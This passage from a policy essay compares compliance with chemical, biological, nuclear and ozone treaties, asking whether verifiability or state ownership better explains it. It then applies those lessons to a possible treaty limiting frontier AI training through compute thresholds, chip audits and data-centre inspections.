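| Declared chemical weapons | States | High | Inspection and constant monitoring | Yes, though late |
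| Undeclared chemical weapons | States | Low | Challenge inspections, which nobody requested | Syria did not, nor did Russia according to the United States |
| Chemical industry | Mostly private firms | Medium | Declarations, national law and sample inspections | Largely, as far as outsiders know |
| Declared nuclear material | States and private firms | High | Audits, seals, cameras and inspections | Mostly |
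| Secret nuclear weapons work | States | Low | Very weak before 1997 | Iraq and North Korea did not |
| CFC production | Mostly private firms | Medium, because the gases show up in the air | National reports, trade measures and air sampling | Mostly, with some delays and illegal production |

Ownership explains these results poorly, because states ran the activity in both the best case (declared chemical weapons) and the worst (the Soviet biological program). The American biological program was also state-run, but it stopped on a president's order, while the Soviet program grew after its government signed a treaty.

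Verifiability better explains compliance, which was good where outsiders could see the activity and poor where they could not. The best evidence comes from a single country, post-Soviet Russia, which inherited chemical and biological weapons programs that were both in the hands of its military. Russia destroyed its declared chemical weapons under inspection but never opened its military biological laboratories to outsiders, which no treaty required it to do.

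That comparison has its own flaw, because Russia may have been more willing to give up its chemical weapons. Soviet planners already saw them as secondary to nuclear weapons, according to a senior officer whom Zilinskas quotes, and Western governments helped pay to destroy the chemical stockpile. Governments also choose how verifiable a treaty will be. They accept inspectors most readily where they have little to hide or no longer want the weapon, so compliance that seems to result from inspections may partly result from the willingness that led governments to accept them.

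The Montreal Protocol supports the same doubt. Its formal checks were weaker than those on chemical weapons, yet most producers complied because the largest of them had found a way to profit from the rule. North Korea, by contrast, had inspectors but expelled them because it wanted a bomb. A party's desire to comply may matter as much as the ability of others to detect violations.

State ownership still makes some difference. A state can give a program military secrecy, a false civilian identity and a secret police force that removes hospital records. No chemical company could have hidden 40 sites from its own government for two decades. A state can also stop a program faster than a regulator can, as Nixon did. Public control therefore seems to make both better and worse outcomes possible, and Yeltsin's experience suggests that a leader needs practical as well as legal authority over the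 program.

Four cases cannot settle the question. They are famous and were chosen to illustrate different arrangements, so a larger or random sample of treaties might look different. The record also excludes cheating that was never discovered. If the Soviet director had not defected in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might have kept a much better reputation for years.

The hardest problem is that private and state programs had different purposes in all four cases. Hardly any company wants to make nerve gas, so the good record of inspected chemical plants mostly shows that firms will prove they are not doing something they never meant to do. The states that cheated wanted what the treaties banned. Private AI firms also want to train the models that a treaty might forbid, and their investors expect results. None of the four cases involved private firms with that much to lose, so the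 cases cannot show that firms would be easier to bind than governments.

### Where AI training resembles these cases

Like microbiology, AI has so many peaceful uses that an inspector cannot judge a site by its equipment. A civilian organisation could also give cover to a military project, as Biopreparat did, so a treaty on AI would need to cover national laboratories and subsidised companies whatever they call themselves. But negotiators could define the forbidden activity by the amount of computation used in training rather than by its purpose. Belfield notes that regulators use this measure, with 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold in 2024, because they often learn what a model can do only after training.

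Computation is easier to measure than intent. While a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe, a frontier training run needs a huge data centre for months. Once training ends, AI resembles biology much more closely, because the weights fit on a few storage devices and anyone who has them can make more copies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for an industry with both public and private developers. Governments could declare their large data centres, require companies to admit inspectors and apply the same rules to ministries. Many data centres could switch to permitted work, as 23 chemical weapons factories did. The comparison fails for destruction. Inspectors can watch a disposal plant destroy a rocket and know that it is gone, but if a government deletes a model in front of them, they cannot be sure that it was the only copy.

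The IAEA's audits of plutonium under nuclear safeguards offer a model for auditing AI chips. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which might reassure a government that wants to protect its secrets.

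Such an audit covers only the chips an auditor knows about, so it would miss a secret program like Iraq's. Inspectors would also need to look for undeclared data centres by checking chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed slowly, but better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. A computation threshold that catches every dangerous model one year could therefore miss some two years later.

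An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would have another problem. If it let the United States and China keep building frontier models while everyone else abstained, it might limit the number of national programs, but the two leaders could still race each other. Middle powers would have the same complaint that non-nuclear states have made since 1970 about Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause.

The AI industry resembles the one the Montreal Protocol regulated, both in its small number of leading firms and in what those firms say they want. The laboratory heads who backed a slowdown in September 2026 were in a position somewhat like DuPont's in 1986, when the American industry accepted limits that would also bind its foreign competitors. Trade measures could also work for AI, because developers depend on a few makers of advanced chips.

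DuPont, though, gave up 2 percent of its sales and could offer the same customers another product. Frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither has a safer substitute that earns as much. A secret training run also leaves no trace in the air that scientists on another continent can measure.
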